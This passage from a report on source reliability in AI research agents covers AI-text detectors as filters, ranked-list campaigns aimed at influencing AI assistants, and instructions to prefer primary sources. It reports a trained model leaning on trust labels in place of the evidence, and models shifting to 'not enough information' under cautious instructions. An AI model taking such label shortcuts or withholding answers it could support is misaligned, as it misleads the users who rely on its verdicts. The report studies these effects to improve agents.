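Reinforcement learning raised the rate of changed verdicts in the larger Qwen3 model from 10.5 to 15 percent, even though the reward had no term for trust. One likely reason is that every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could learn to rely on the label instead of reading the evidence. Adding reward terms for the proper use of trust labels didn't fix this. Training on each claim with both sets of labels helped the smaller model in four of six tests, but had no detectable effect on the larger one.

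### AI detectors as filters

An AI detector could remove AI-generated pages before the agent reads them. The benefit depends on how much worse those pages are than human-written ones, which the audits of AI search tools did not measure.

Suppose a search returns 20 AI-generated pages, 8 of them unreliable, and 80 human-written pages, 12 of them unreliable. A filter that catches 70 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones would remove about 6 of the 20 unreliable pages and 10 of the 80 reliable ones. It would remove more reliable pages than unreliable ones even though the AI pages in this example are more than twice as likely to be unreliable. The filter would do much better on a topic where nearly all the AI pages came from content farms.

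A filter based on an AI-text detector would also remove good pages, such as a hairdresser's AI-written price list and papers by researchers who used AI to polish their English. Using the detector's score in the reward would have the same drawbacks, and it would also teach the agent to prefer text that looks human, including false pages written by people. Publishers would have another reason to disguise AI text, and detectors already miss more of it when a model imitates a particular author.

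Filters that look for other features of the text can also become outdated quickly. In March 2026, a Chinese television program exposed the use of ranked lists to influence AI assistants. In the network that *GEOHunter* studied, the share of Bilibili promotions with ranked-list titles fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until early September, then switched to other formats within days. Some of the new articles warned readers about misleading rankings before presenting the brand's "real" standing. The network may have changed formats to avoid detection, or its clients may have wanted something different.

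### Instructions to prefer primary sources

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent what a good source is. Anthropic did this after its early agents kept choosing content farms over academic PDFs and personal blogs, and reported in June 2025 that the advice "helped resolve this issue". A developer could measure the effect by running the same questions with and without the advice and grading the sources the agent cites.

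Anthropic's example counts some personal blogs among the good sources that the agents had overlooked. Authority scores would often exclude these blogs. The decision tree's sixth check ranks personal blogs last, below corporate communications, and *DREAM* puts unverified blogs in its lowest band. An agent told to find whoever did the original work could reach a scientist's blog or a small shop's price list without treating every blog or shop as reliable.

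Anthropic found that its agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so it instructed them to start with short, broad ones. Shorter, broader queries might also help agents avoid some data voids, although Anthropic didn't test that.

But instructions can have unintended effects. When Su and colleagues told their models to base the verdict on the evidence and use trust labels only to adjust their confidence and searching, the models changed their verdicts more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the main test, the smaller trained model's rate rose from 8.9 to 20 percent. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "not enough information", probably because the same instructions advised against giving a verdict when only low-trust evidence was available. A research agent given similar instructions might refuse to answer a question that a small, little-known site answers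 correctly.
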